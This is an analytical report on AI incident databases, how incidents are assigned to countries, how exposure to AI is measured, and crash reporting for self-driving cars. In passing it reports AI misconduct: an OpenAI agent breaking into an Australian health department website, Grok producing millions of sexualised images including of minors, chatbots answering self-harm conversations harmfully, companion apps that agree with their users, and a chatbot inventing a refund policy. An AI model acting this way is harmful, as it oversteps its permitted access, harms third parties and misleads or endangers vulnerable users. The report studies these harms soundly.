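| Disclosure | Users complained publicly and the developer, xAI, issued a statement | The lender has no reason to speak up and no applicant can afford to sue |
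| Capture | A famous American product made headlines in English | A local article, if there is one, may never reach an editor or carry an AI tag |
| Scope | Hate speech counts as harm to people or communities | Discrimination would count as a violation of rights |

The credit score would probably pass the last filter easily, but it fails a much earlier one. In Mengesha and colleagues' example, nobody notices the pattern before the lender replaces the system. A broader definition of "incident" would not get such a case counted. The credit score may well have hurt more people than Grok's posts did, so a database can be full of real incidents and still give a poor picture of where most of the harm is.

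The first four filters depend on the country where the harm happens, including its press, courts and companies, while the last two depend mainly on the database. Cases where two databases disagree about the same part of the world can therefore be informative.

### African incidents in the AIM and the AIID

*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) found that African countries accounted for about 1.3% of incidents in the AIM and about 4.2% of those in the AIID from February 2020 to July 2026. Both shares are far below Africa's share of the world's population, which is nearly a fifth, or more than 1.5 billion people, although lower use of AI would explain some of the gap.

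Iradukunda attributes the shortfall mainly to harms that never become public because few organisations in Africa monitor AI. The recorded incidents fit this explanation. Most are deepfakes, scams and other harms involving false information, which are relatively easy for outsiders to find. Harms that occur inside institutions or affect many people slightly rarely appear.

But harms that nobody reports are missing from both databases, so they can't explain why the AIID's African share is three times the AIM's. That difference must come from which reports each database finds, what it counts as an incident, or how it groups reports. The AIID's editors deliberately check African news and fact-checking services. In its roundup for February to April, the AI Incident Database (2026) explains that it's important to look beyond the English-language press because many scams rely on a person or institution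 that is familiar locally. The AIM's duplicates may also contribute, because an American lawsuit that stays in the news for months can produce several AIM entries, while a scam that one Kenyan newspaper covers once will produce at most one.

The AIM probably records more African incidents than the AIID, even though they make up a smaller share of its entries. Applying the percentages to Mengesha and colleagues' totals gives roughly 60 African incidents in the AIID and between 120 and 190 entries in the AIM, depending on whether hazards are included. The African share is lower in the AIM because it records, or duplicates, far more incidents from everywhere else.

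One continent's share of the records differs by a factor of three between two databases that both aim to cover the whole world, for reasons that have little to do with what happened there. Comparisons between countries therefore need caution. The share of a country with a third or more of the records can't vary by the same factor, but it also depends on which database an analyst picks. *RiskNet (2026)*, a newer open dataset, collects news in several languages and matches reports of the same incident, which could reduce both problems.

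### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends (2026)*, a January 2026 conference talk by the monitor's developers, describes the share as stable. Both calculate the share by dividing the number of incidents and hazards by the number of AI-related events in Event Registry.

The ratio helps account for growth in AI news coverage. If Event Registry adds more outlets, or if newspapers write twice as much about every aspect of AI, the incident count will rise even if AI does no more harm than before. Total AI news will rise too, so the ratio will stay about the same. A flat or falling ratio therefore suggests that much of the growth in the AIM's count accompanies general growth in AI news. It is also evidence against harm taking up a growing share of the coverage.

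The share of AI news events that are harmful can't show whether AI is getting safer, because the amount of AI news is a poor measure of exposure. Suppose AI events in the news go from 1,000 a day to 3,000, and harmful ones from 20 to 40. The share falls from 2% to 1.3%, even though reported harms doubled. With that same fall in the share, reported harm per use would have risen by a third if AI use grew by half over the period, but fallen by half if use quadrupled.

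The ratio can also fall because editors lose interest. For example, they may stop covering deepfake scams once the scams become common. The AIM also counts warnings and forecasts as hazards, so the ratio will drop if public figures make fewer speeches about the dangers of AI.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) has similar limits. It sorts the AIM's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. The shares add up to 100%, so a surge in deepfake stories lowers the other themes' shares. Privacy's share, for example, could fall in a year with a record number of privacy incidents.

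## Which country does an incident belong to?

Comparing countries requires a rule for which country, if any, each incident counts towards. The choice of rule hardly matters when an incident is local. The OECD's *Grok AI Used to Generate Explicit Images of Minor* (2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which a woman in Wyoming alleges that her stepfather used the chatbot Grok to make over 7,000 explicit images from a childhood photo of her. Grok's developer, xAI, is also American, so almost any rule would assign the incident to the United States.

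Many AI incidents cross borders, though, because one company can offer the same system nearly everywhere. An incident could belong to the country where the harm occurred, where somebody deployed the system, where the person misusing it was, where the developer is based, or where the press reported it. If a fraudster in Spain uses an American company's voice-cloning tool to phone a pensioner in Chile, and a Mexican newspaper breaks the story, the incident could belong to any of the four countries.

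Deployment is harder to assign to a country. It could mean offering the tool to customers, which happened in every country where the company accepts them, or using it against a victim, which happened in Spain. Atherton and McGregor allow both meanings, since their "deployer" can be a company that operates a system or an attacker who uses it.

### What the databases record

The AIM comes closest to recording where the harm happened. According to the OECD, its software labels each entry with "the country where it occurred". The OECD doesn't explain how the software should choose when parts of an event happened in different countries.

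A batch of 17 entries from 9 and 10 November 2026, listed by the OECD, gives an idea of what happens in practice. Sixteen have exactly one country and one has none. Four of them involve American AI systems but count towards other countries:

| What happened | Country in the AIM |
|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department's website | Australia |
| A breach exposed data from over 100 Korean corporate accounts with Anthropic's Claude | Korea |
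| A Korean official uploaded photos of 189 committee members to ChatGPT | Korea |
| A man forged documents with ChatGPT for a fake £154 million takeover bid | United Kingdom |

Assigning incidents to the developer's country would move all four to the United States, raising its count from three of the 17 to seven. Seventeen entries are far too few to estimate a national share, but they show how much the choice of rule can matter.

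The entry without a country is about a biometric border system whose failures caused long airport queues in many European countries. Another entry, about shopping scams on TikTok and Instagram, is labelled "Serbia", although neither its summary nor the software's explanation mentions Serbia. The articles probably came from Serbian outlets. If so, an incident with no clear location can be assigned to the country where the story was published.

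The AIID's core fields don't include country. Atherton and McGregor have editors record the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved, so an analyst who wants national totals has to work out the countries afterwards. Searching the text for country names would skew the totals, because under the house style editors identify local American events by state and add the country to foreign ones where the place would otherwise be unclear. For example, a search for "United States" would miss a crash described as happening in Arizona.

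Some older AIID entries do have a location, because researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recorded the "location or locations where the incident played out". Of the 100 incidents in the AIID's *CSETv0*, 27 are labeled "Global", the most common value. Only six are labeled "United States", partly because the annotators entered some American places, such as "Palo Alto, CA", separately. CSET's later classifications covered just 214 incidents as of *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

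AIAAIC lets users filter its entries by location, according to a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. It is unclear from the description whether "location" means where the harm occurred, where the system was deployed or where the company is based. An entry can apparently list more than one country, since Agarwal and Nene's 46.9% figure is for entries that listed the United States alone.

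### The Grok images

In the last days of 2025, X users began replying to other people's photos, asking Grok to undress the person shown. Grok generated and posted about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, including about 23,000 that probably depicted minors, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026).

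The victims lived in many countries. They included a musician in Rio de Janeiro, a British member of parliament and an American influencer, according to reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1329*. VnExpress' *Malaysia blocks access to Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2026) reports that Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. On Monday, the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

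The first five rows of the table count the whole affair as one incident and assign it to every country that meets the rule. The last row uses the AIM's own entries, which number at least 15.

| Rule | US | UK | Brazil | India | Malaysia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the harm fell | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | probably 1 | probably 1 |
| Where X offered Grok | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Where the people misusing it were | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
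| Where the developer is based | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Where the AIID's sources appeared | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AIM summaries that mention the country | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

Even locating the harm takes some guesswork. The OECD's *X Removes Obscene AI-Generated Content After Government Warning* (2026) describes content targeting women in India and reports that X blocked over 3,500 posts. Malaysia had 17 complaints, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Temporarily Bans Grok AI After Harmful Content Incident* (2026), and Indonesia blocked the service over the images. Both countries probably had victims, but a complaint or a ban doesn't establish where the person in an image lived.

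Every entry in the misuse row is "unknown" because the people who typed the requests could have been anywhere. This is a general weakness of the rule, since people who use AI to abuse or defraud others usually have good reason to hide their location.

The deployment row would change if it were based on where the company operates. X is American, but its European headquarters are in Ireland, so the Irish data protection authority oversees it in the EU. That authority opened its own investigation into Grok on 17 February, ThePrint reported. Ireland could therefore be assigned an incident just because X has its European headquarters there.

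Of the AIID's 29 reports, 20 come from American websites, six from British ones and three from Reuters. None comes from Malaysia or Indonesia, the first two countries to block the service. Counting every outlet that covered the story would instead give South Africa and Vietnam an incident each, just because outlets there ran wire stories. South Africa's The Herald published a Reuters roundup, *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), and Vietnam's VnExpress took its story from the news agency AFP.

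The first of the AIM's 15 entries, the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Prompting Global Backlash and Regulatory Action* (2026), is dated 8 January, and the last, the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Harmful Deepfakes, Prompting Investigations and Institutional Withdrawals* (2026), is dated 10 February. Many of the entries are about a government's response. Malaysia's ban alone has two entries, dated a day apart: the one with the 17 complaints and the OECD's *Malaysia Blocks X Platform's Grok AI Over Harmful Content Generation* (2026).

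Malaysia appears most often in the summaries because its government acted early and forcefully, although nothing suggests that it had the most victims. A country that did nothing about the images would probably have had fewer entries.

The last row counts mentions, so it overstates what each country would get in the AIM's own tally, which seems to assign each entry at most one country. For example, the OECD's *Philippines Bans Grok AI Over Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026) also mentions Malaysia and Indonesia. Three of the 15 summaries mention no individual country, including the OECD's *EU Investigates X's AI Grok for Generating Non-Consensual Sexual Images* (2026). The gap between the rules is still very large, since only three summaries mention the United States, while assigning incidents to the developer's country would give it all 15.

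The AIID avoids this multiplication because Atherton and McGregor treat a ban, a lawsuit or an investigation as a response to an existing incident. But they prefer separate incidents when victims, dates or countries are independently documented and a separate record would be useful, and they allow part of a larger episode to have its own record. Incident 1329 links to one such record, about users who used Grok to sexualise images of a woman after an immigration agent shot her dead in Minneapolis. An analyst who assigned incidents to countries by place of harm could therefore count two American incidents in the affair and none that belonged to Brazil alone.

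### American surveillance technology in China

In the Grok case, people were harmed in the developer's country and elsewhere. In a September 2025 OECD entry, *US Tech Firms' AI Systems Enable Mass Surveillance and Human Rights Abuses*, the developers were American and the harm occurred in China. The entry draws on an Associated Press investigation, which found that IBM, Cisco, Nvidia and other American companies had sold surveillance and predictive policing technology to the Chinese authorities. Police used such systems to track and detain people, including Uyghurs and Tibetans.

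The harm occurred in China, where the police deployed the systems and the people misusing them were located. The developers are American, though some of the articles also mention suppliers from other countries. The entry includes more than two dozen articles, mostly from American, British, Indian and Canadian outlets. Under the AIM's stated rule, the incident should count towards China, but counting by developer or by where the articles were published would make it mainly American.

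The choice affects how the United States compares with China, but not the total for leading AI countries, since both are among them. With the Grok images, however, assigning incidents to the developer's country counts harm suffered in Brazil or Malaysia in the American total, which widens the gap between the leading countries and the rest.

### Events in several countries

An analyst who assigns incidents to the country where the harm occurred must still decide how to count an event that harmed people in 20 countries. The analyst can exclude it, count it as one full incident in each country, or divide a single incident among them.

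Suppose a database has 100 incidents, of which 27 are global (as in CSET's sample), 30 happened only in the United States, and 43 happened only in other countries. The last two figures are invented.

| Treatment of the 27 global incidents | American incidents | American share |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 30 of 73 | 41% |
| Give each one in full to every country affected, including the US | 57 of 100 | 57% |
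| Divide each one equally among ten countries, including the US | 32.7 of 100 | 33% |

The events and the rule are the same in all three rows, yet the American share ranges from a third to well over half. With full counting, the national shares add up to more than 100%.

The simplest option is to leave out global incidents, which is effectively what happens when a record has no country, as with more than half of the AIM records behind the 2024 AGILE Index. This probably removes some kinds of incident more than others. A hospital's faulty triage software harms people in one place, while a fault in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can harm people in many countries. National totals may therefore omit many of the incidents that frontier developers are most likely to cause.

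### Matching the rule to the claim

A few countries build most of the AI that the rest of the world uses. Counting incidents by the developer's country would therefore assign most of them to those countries, even if their systems were safer than anyone else's. Counting them by where the harm occurred mostly measures where people use AI, regardless of who built it.

The claim that leading AI countries have more incidents in total can mean two things. It can mean that AI from those countries does more harm in the world, which requires counting incidents by the developer's country. Or it can mean that people in those countries suffer more incidents, which requires counting by where the harm occurred. Only the second count would help a resident of the United States judge their own risk.

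An incident rate has to count incidents and exposure for the same people. Incidents in a country should be divided by AI use in that country, and incidents caused by a country's developers should be divided by the number of users those developers have worldwide. Mixing the two can produce a large error. Americans are about 18% of ChatGPT's users, so dividing its worldwide incidents by its American users would make the rate look 5.6 times as high as it is (1 ÷ 0.18). The AGILE Index's ratio of incidents to GDP likewise makes sense only for incidents that happened in the country.

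To show that harms at the frontier are worse or newer, analysts need to know both the developer's country and the place of harm for each incident. For example, American technology sold to China helped cause severe harm there, which analysts would miss if they counted only harm in the United States. Counting only by developer would include this harm but not show that the victims were in China. For new kinds of harm, analysts also need reliable dates to check whether the harm appeared in the developer's country before it appeared elsewhere.

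The best-known figure in this debate, the 67% American share of incidents in the 2024 AGILE Index, came partly from databases like the AIID, where most records didn't list a country. If those incidents were assigned to the developer's home country, the share is high partly because American companies build much of the world's AI. If they were assigned to the country where the harm occurred, the share depends heavily on how much Americans use AI compared with everyone else.

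## How much of the difference between countries comes from wider use of AI?

Americans use AI more than the average person in the world, but less than people in 20 other countries. Their above-average use probably explains some of the American lead in recorded incidents. The estimated share ranges from a small part of the lead to nearly all of it, depending on which available measure of use one chooses.

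Wider use of AI raises a country's total number of incidents even if each use is no more dangerous. Countries that build advanced AI also tend to be rich and well connected, so people there can adopt it early and widely.

The countries that build the most AI don't always use it the most. The United States leads the world in AI innovation but ranks 21st in adoption, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. In the first quarter of 2026, 31.3% of people aged 15 to 64 in the United States used generative AI, compared with 42.2% in the United Kingdom and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The United Arab Emirates had built none of the important AI systems in the 2024 AGILE Index.

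China (16.4%) and India (17.6%) have much lower rates of AI use, but their populations are so large that each probably has more than twice as many users as the United States. If incidents followed the number of users, both would have more incidents than the United States. The number of users therefore can't explain the American lead in incidents over China or India, though it could explain part of the lead over the United Kingdom, which has roughly a quarter as many users.

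### What to divide by

The simplest denominator is population, which counts a person who has never opened a chatbot the same as someone who uses one all day. That makes it a poor measure of exposure for most chatbot harms. It works better for harms to people who aren't using AI themselves, such as deepfake victims.

The AGILE Index uses GDP, which is a rough stand-in for AI use. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between GDP and the share of people who use AI. But rich countries also tend to have more journalists, lawyers and regulators, who expose harms. Dividing incident counts by GDP may therefore remove some of the difference in how fully countries record incidents, along with the difference in use, and we can't tell from the result how much of each it removed.

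Counting AI users is more direct. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. It uses anonymised data from its own software and adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. Misra and colleagues' version of the measure covers 147 economies, more than any other source here.

Microsoft's estimates are less reliable for some countries. Twelve West African countries, from Mauritania to Nigeria, have identical figures in all three reported periods, so these must be regional estimates. Coverage is also limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Microsoft estimates that China's rate rose by only 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, while the world's rose by 1.5. Adoption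 in China may really have slowed, or Microsoft may be missing people who use Chinese products on Chinese phones.

A count of users also doesn't measure how much each person uses AI. Someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as someone who talks to it for hours every night, although the second person has far more chances to be harmed. A count of conversations would be better, but only AI companies have that data, and each has it only for its own products.

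Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on use by country, in its Economic Index. The United States accounted for 21.6% of the use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.ai, in 2025. India came second, with 5.8% in Anthropic's data for that November. India's share is small for its population, and it ranked 98th of 116 countries in use per working-age person, at 0.28 times the expected level, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026). The index doesn't cover Chinese use because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

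OpenAI's chatbot has many more users, but the company's published data are less useful for this purpose. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers only individual plans, not business accounts. The American share of about 18% that Mengesha and colleagues use comes from a website that compiles statistics.

*How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many different people visited the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites and divided by population. Average use across the countries studied rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. Those countries all belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which China hasn't joined, and a measure based on three American chatbots would miss most Chinese use anyway. Microsoft (2026) found that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, has its strongest adoption in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus.

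These sources provide little information about AI use inside businesses. If a bank uses AI to refuse loans, applicants can be harmed without using AI themselves. Business adoption would be a better denominator for such cases, but Mollins and colleagues point out that official surveys such as Eurostat's often cover a limited set of countries and years. Their own measure also leaves out AI that companies build into other products. A survey of whether firms use AI at all would count a firm with one chatbot subscription the same as one that uses AI to screen a million job applicants.

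### The American share against five denominators

Zeng and colleagues attribute 27% of the AIM's records for 2024 to the United States. The table compares this share with the American share of several possible denominators. A 1 in the last column would mean that the United States has as many recorded incidents as we would expect from its share of that denominator.

| Denominator | US share of the total | 27% ÷ US share |
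|---|---|---|
| World population | 4.2% | 6.4 |
| AI users (Microsoft's estimate) | 7.2% | 3.8 |
| ChatGPT users | 18% | 1.5 |
| Claude.ai use | 21.6% | 1.3 |
| World GDP | 26% | 1.0 |

The population and GDP rows use rounded figures for 2024, when the United States had 340 million of the world's 8.1 billion people and produced $29 trillion of its $111 trillion output. The row for AI users applies Microsoft's rates of AI use for the first half of 2025 (26.3% in the United States and 15.1% worldwide) to about 220 million Americans of working age and 5.3 billion people worldwide.

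The United States has 6.4 times as many recorded incidents as expected from its population. Americans are about 1.7 times as likely as the average person to use AI, and adjusting for this lowers the ratio to 3.8. On this measure, wider use explains a fairly small part of the gap.

The ChatGPT and Claude rows suggest that use explains most of the gap, but they overstate the American share of the world's AI use because they leave out Chinese products and the hundreds of millions of people who could be using them. Microsoft's estimate probably understates that share. It counts people, and if Americans use AI more heavily than others do, they account for more than 7.2% of use. So if the 27% is right, the true excess per unit of chatbot use is probably between 1.3 and 3.8.

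The incidents are from 2024 and the figures on use are from 2025, but this makes little difference. The American rate of AI use was 1.74 times the world's in the first half of 2025 and 1.76 times in the second quarter of 2026, when the rates were 33.0% and 18.8%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

A bigger problem is that all three measures of use cover only generative AI. Facial recognition, credit scoring and self-driving cars also produce incidents, and the number of people using chatbots is a poor guide to how often a country's police use facial recognition. Miles driven is a better denominator for robotaxis, but it can't be added to a count of conversations.

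### What the missing countries do to the result

In the GDP row, adjusting for the size of the economy appears to remove the American excess entirely, but that result depends on records to which the AIM assigned no country. The 27% appears to be a share of all the AIM's records, and in 2023 only about 46% of them had an identified origin.

If the same was true in 2024, the United States had 27 of every 46 records with a known country, or 59%. Using 59% would more than double every excess in the last column, to 2.3 for GDP, 2.7 for Claude.ai use, and about 8 for AI users.

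Which figure is better depends on what is in the other 54% of records. If they have the same mix of countries as the rest, the 59% is right. If they are all foreign incidents that the software failed to assign to a country, the 27% is right. The American share would be 81% if they were all American, but that is very unlikely. Some presumably belong to no single country, like the failures of Europe's border system. Nobody has published a breakdown, so the American excess per AI user could be anything from about 4 to 8.

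The AIM's later revision may have changed the American share too. If the old software flagged more false incidents in English-language articles than the new software does, the share will have fallen.

### China, the United Kingdom and India

Zeng and colleagues don't give 2024 shares for the other three countries in the text of their report, so a comparison has to use the older shares from the 2024 AGILE Index, which cover 14 countries and come from databases other than the AIM. In the table, the United States is 100 in every row except the one for AI users.

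| | United States | China | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| AI users, first half of 2025 | 58 million | 150 million | 16 million | 141 million |
| Incidents per person | 100 | 3 | 48 | 1 |
| Incidents per dollar of GDP | 100 | 22 | 79 | 41 |
| Incidents per AI user | 100 | 5 | 35 | 2 |

The United States ranks first on every measure, but the order of the other three countries changes. By total incidents, China is second, the United Kingdom third and India last. Relative to GDP, the United Kingdom is second, India third and China last. The United Kingdom is also second on all the remaining measures.

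The United Kingdom is the most informative comparison because it is the most similar to the United States in language and income. The United States has about ten times as many recorded incidents, mostly because it has five times as many people. Per person, it has about twice as many. Per AI user, it has almost three times as many, because British people are more likely to use AI than Americans are. Higher adoption therefore can't explain why the United States has more incidents per person, unless Americans who use AI use it much more than British users do.

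India's result depends almost entirely on how AI use is measured. Its rate of incidents per AI user is 2% of the American rate by Microsoft's count of users, but about 21% when Claude.ai use is the denominator. This is probably because many people in India use AI only a little, or use free products from other companies, while Claude's Indian users do a lot of software work. The two measures therefore describe different kinds of exposure. Claude.ai use is more suitable for studying harm from coding agents, and Microsoft's count is more suitable for studying bad medical advice from chatbots.

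China's figure is the hardest to interpret. If Microsoft missed half of China's AI users, the correct figure per user would be about 3 instead of 5, which would widen the gap with the United States. The technology is broadly similar in both countries, so it is hard to believe that the American rate of harm per user is 20 or more times the Chinese rate. More likely, these databases miss most incidents in China, and also in India, where the gap per user is even wider.

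The incident shares are also older than the figures on use. Many of the incidents must date from before ChatGPT, when few people used generative AI anywhere. The table is good enough to show a tenfold difference, but a difference of 20% or 30%, such as the one between the United States and the United Kingdom by GDP, could easily come from the mismatch in dates.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

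When incident counts are poor, analysts can estimate the number of harms from other evidence. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for this called SORT, short for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The analyst first specifies these four things in a question of the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?"

The analyst estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurements, such as official crash filings, are the best evidence. If there are none, the analyst combines partial sources or, if that isn't possible, asks experts for a plausible range. If the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst must not give an estimate. Incident databases provide only a minimum for the true number of harms.

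The trends in exposure and in harm per exposure together give one of four results. The result is "escalating" if both are rising, "receding" if neither is, "mitigating" if exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls, and "concentrating" if exposure is falling while harm per exposure rises.

Their main example is the one about chatbots and self-harm, in which exposure tripled between 2024 and 2025 while harm rose by two thirds. Nobody has counted these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues built the estimate in steps:

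1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied by 18% to get the American users, then scaled up to include other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic.
3. They multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
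4. They multiplied by the share of such conversations in which ChatGPT responded badly. They put this at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI released newer models.

Following the same steps for single weeks shows something that the yearly totals hide. The July figures below interpolate between January and December 2025.

| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
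|---|---|---|---|
| American chatbot users per week | 34 million | about 160 million | 243 million |
| Conversations about self-harm per week | 51,000 | about 240,000 | 365,000 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Harmful conversations per week | 31,000 | about 140,000 | 29,000 |

On these assumptions, harmful conversations rose more than fourfold in 18 months and then fell to slightly below their starting level, even though there were seven times as many users. The yearly totals show only a rise. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and a fall within the same period.

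They classify the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. To test that classification, they ran a simulation in which the harm estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. The result was mitigating in 58.6% of runs and escalating in 9.8%. In the other 31.6%, at least one of the trends was too flat to classify.

The biggest assumption is that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so the assumption matters more for 2025 than for 2024. Many of the best-known cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to companion apps such as Character.AI. Those apps tend to agree with their users, and OpenAI's improvements would not have changed how they behave.

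### Use and incidents over time

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 insurance study, applies the same idea to frontier AI as a whole. It compares an index of incidents with an index of usage and finds that usage was growing faster. Both indices combine several data series, and the study repeats the comparison with one or two series left out at a time to check that the result doesn't depend on any single source.

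If ChatGPT's weekly users rose steadily between the dates with figures given earlier in this section, they averaged about 220 million in 2024 and 575 million in 2025, an increase by a factor of 2.6. The AIID's incident count grew by a factor of 1.55 and the AIM's revised count by about 1.7, so recorded incidents per ChatGPT user fell by roughly 35% to 40%.

The answer changes if use is measured by the share of people who use chatbots. In the countries that Mollins and colleagues studied, that share rose by just over half during 2025, about as fast as the AIID's incident count. Incidents relative to use therefore hardly changed, although the periods overlap only partly. Use of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, has grown much faster than either measure suggests. Microsoft reports that agents were involved in 83,000 accepted code changes on the software platform GitHub in May 2025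 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold increase. No incident database has grown nearly as fast, so recorded incidents per agent task have almost certainly fallen.

The ratio of recorded incidents to use could fall because AI became safer or because the press lost interest in familiar failures. The insurance study lists the validity of its two indices as a limitation, since neither measures harm or use directly.

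Despite this ratio, the study's contributors, who include insurers and AI researchers, conclude that "insurability is trending the wrong way". Agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability, and the worst incidents are getting worse. The contributors contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful death cases of 2025. More than 80% of deployments also depend on three companies' models, so one fault could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. An insurer's losses can rise even as incidents per user fall, if a few incidents are very large.

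### From trends to countries

A trend over time is weak evidence of which country has the higher rate. A constant bias in a country's records cancels out when the country is compared with itself over time, but not when the United States is compared with India, because the biases in their records differ.

The self-harm estimate also cannot show whether rates differ between countries. Its American figures are OpenAI's worldwide rates multiplied by the number of American users. The same calculation for the United Kingdom would give the same share of harmful conversations, whatever British users experienced. To detect a difference, an analyst would need OpenAI to publish its rates for each country.

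Trends suggest that early adoption could raise a country's rate of harm. On Mengesha and colleagues' assumptions, a person who turned to a chatbot about self-harm in 2024 had a 60% chance of a harmful response, compared with 8% in late 2025. A country where most people started early would have had a larger share of its conversations with the worse models, and so more harm per conversation over the two years than a country that started late, even if people in both had access to the same chatbot on any given day. An analyst can check for this by comparing countries month by month.

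Between 2023 and 2024, the number of incidents recorded in the AIM grew 1.8-fold for the United States and 2.1-fold for the rest of the world. Microsoft has no figures on AI use for those years, but between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, use grew by 19% in the United States and 18% worldwide. If American use also grew at about the same rate as use elsewhere in 2024, recorded incidents per user fell by about 14% in the United States relative to other countries. Better detection of incidents abroad could produce the same result, and a fall of that size would still leave the United States with several times as many recorded incidents per AI user as the rest of the world.

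## What do incident rates show where exposure is measured, as with self-driving cars?

Self-driving cars are the best available test of whether a high number of incidents means a high incident rate. In the United States, companies must by law report many of their crashes, and some also publish how many miles their cars have driven. Researchers can divide crashes by miles to get a rate, without having to estimate exposure from web traffic or GDP. Crashes are also much easier to notice than bad advice from a chatbot.

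### What American companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has collected crash reports under a standing order since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human stays attentive. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

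| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | Not required |
| Property damage above $1,000 | The following month | Not required |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | The following month | Not required |

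Companies must report alleged crashes even before verifying them, and can be fined up to $27,874 a day for a violation. Serious crashes, at least, should therefore be much more likely to be recorded than in a database that relies on news articles.

The 2025 revision changed which crashes companies have to report. The previous version covered every crash involving an automated driving system, however minor, and often required several companies to report the same crash, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. A drop in reports after June 2025 could be due entirely to the new rules.

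NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and the agency declined to add that requirement in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May. NHTSA uses the reports as an early warning of defects and says the programme isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

NHTSA's forecasts show how crash counts could mislead. The agency expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving and 3,704 involving Level 2 assistance, but the first figure includes many minor crashes of a kind that Level 2 manufacturers don't have to report. Counting only the five-day reports reverses the order, with 2,810 for automated driving and 3,704 for Level 2. Neither comparison shows which has the higher crash rate, because far more cars have Level 2 assistance and nobody has to report how far they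 drive with it on.

California has collected mileage for longer, but with a large gap. Companies testing self-driving cars there had to report collisions within ten days and file their test mileage every year. The mileage came with a list of "disengagements", the occasions when a safety driver took over. Companies didn't have to file these reports for cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

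The gap covers most of Waymo's driving. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, says Waymo reported about 3.3 million test miles in California for 2025. Waymo says its cars had driven almost 150 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area by June 2026.

Disengagement counts are also a poor substitute for crash counts. Nuro, another developer, had 244 disengagements in 157,561 test miles, or about one every 650 miles. But a company that tells its safety drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will have more disengagements than a careless one. The DMV says it did not design these reports for comparing companies.

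On 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules that the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the most comprehensive in the country. They replace disengagements with measures such as system failures and hard braking. The DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* requires companies with deployment permits to report every quarter how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode. They must also send the DMV the crash reports they file with NHTSA, and this duty continues even if NHTSA rescinds its reporting order. With crashes and miles for commercial fleets in one place, analysts should be able to calculate crash rates without relying on the companies' own publications.

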